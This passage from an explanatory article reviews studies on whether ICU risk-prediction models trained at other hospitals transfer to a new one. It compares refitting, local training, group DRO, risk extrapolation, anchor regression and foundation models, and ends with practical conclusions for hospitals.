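Other studies also suggest that refitting and local training are each useful in some settings. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), a network pretrained on pooled records and fine-tuned on a different database predicted deaths better than conventionally trained models did, particularly when that database was smaller than 5,000. By contrast, in *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, a model from many institutions that predicted whether hospitalized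 children would need intensive care did much worse at a single hospital, where new models built with the same method from local data did very well. That label depends on local conditions such as free beds and staffing, so other hospitals' records can be misleading.

### Specialized methods or more data

Rockenschaub and colleagues found that methods meant to improve generalization had little benefit in intensive care. They predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis using four databases with 334,812 stays. Moving a model to a new database lowered its AUROC by up to 0.21. They then trained on three databases, tested on the fourth, and compared ERM with five of these methods. The table gives the AUROC for kidney injury for two of the five.

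| Method | Amsterdam | Swiss hospital | 207–208 US hospitals | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

Risk extrapolation had the study's largest gain, on the Swiss data, but large losses on the other three datasets. Across all tasks, group DRO was significantly better than ERM in two of 12 tests and never significantly worse. This is weak evidence for group DRO, because at a threshold of p < 0.1, chance alone could produce an occasional significant result.

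These results contradict those of Londschien and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Neither study compared anchor regression with group DRO or risk extrapolation. Rockenschaub and colleagues chose all settings on validation data from the training databases, which doesn't favor settings that are robust to a new hospital. The gains from anchor regression, however, depend on a well-chosen γ. Rockenschaub and colleagues also left medication and procedures out of the features, although treatment policies are a main reason to expect unstable relationships in intensive care. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024), which introduced the dataset that Londschien and colleagues built on, harmonized treatments across databases.

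The measures differ too. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if the model overestimates everyone's risk in a hospital by the same amount. Anchor regression penalizes this kind of error, which also increases squared error. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, though, because anchor boosting improved the precision-recall measure, which also depends only on the ranking.

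Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on several databases did about as well on a new database as the best model trained on a single one. More varied training data therefore help, because a developer can't know in advance which single database will transfer best.

Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, applied this approach at a much larger scale, training one model on 650,000 stays with over a billion measurements. They report that it beat conventional models and earlier foundation models, including in hospitals it hadn't seen. According to Londschien and colleagues, the model performed as well in a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand local patients, which is similar to their result for anchor boosting. They also cite a "square-root" scaling law from that work, under which quadrupling the external data improves performance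 about as much as doubling the local data.

By that rule, it would take 16 times as much external data to raise its value from 2,000 to 8,000 local patients. Where anchor regression doubled the number of equivalent patients, it matched the gain from quadrupling the external data. This comparison is rough, since it combines different models and assumes the best γ, but it suggests that a robustness penalty can be an easy addition when more hospitals aren't available. The two projects share several authors and much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

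### What a hospital can conclude

A hospital without labeled patients of its own should start with a well-tuned model trained on varied sources that resemble it as closely as possible. If the hospital resembles the sources, it can add an anchor penalty with a γ between 1 and 4. A children's hospital with only adult data has reason to try a larger γ, but the source data can't confirm that choice.

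Collecting data from the hospital's own patients is a better use of effort than refining that guess. A few hundred patients may be enough to show whether the external model, a refitted version or a local model predicts best on patients set aside for testing. The hospital should also compare predicted with observed risks, because Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on pooled data often overestimated risk in a new database even when they ranked patients well.

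*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* concerns a model that three Dutch hospitals already use, each with a version built on its own data. Training the model further for each new hospital is slow and expensive, and small hospitals may not have enough data to do it. The unadjusted external model may remain the only practical option for those hospitals for years, and the choice of γ matters most for them.
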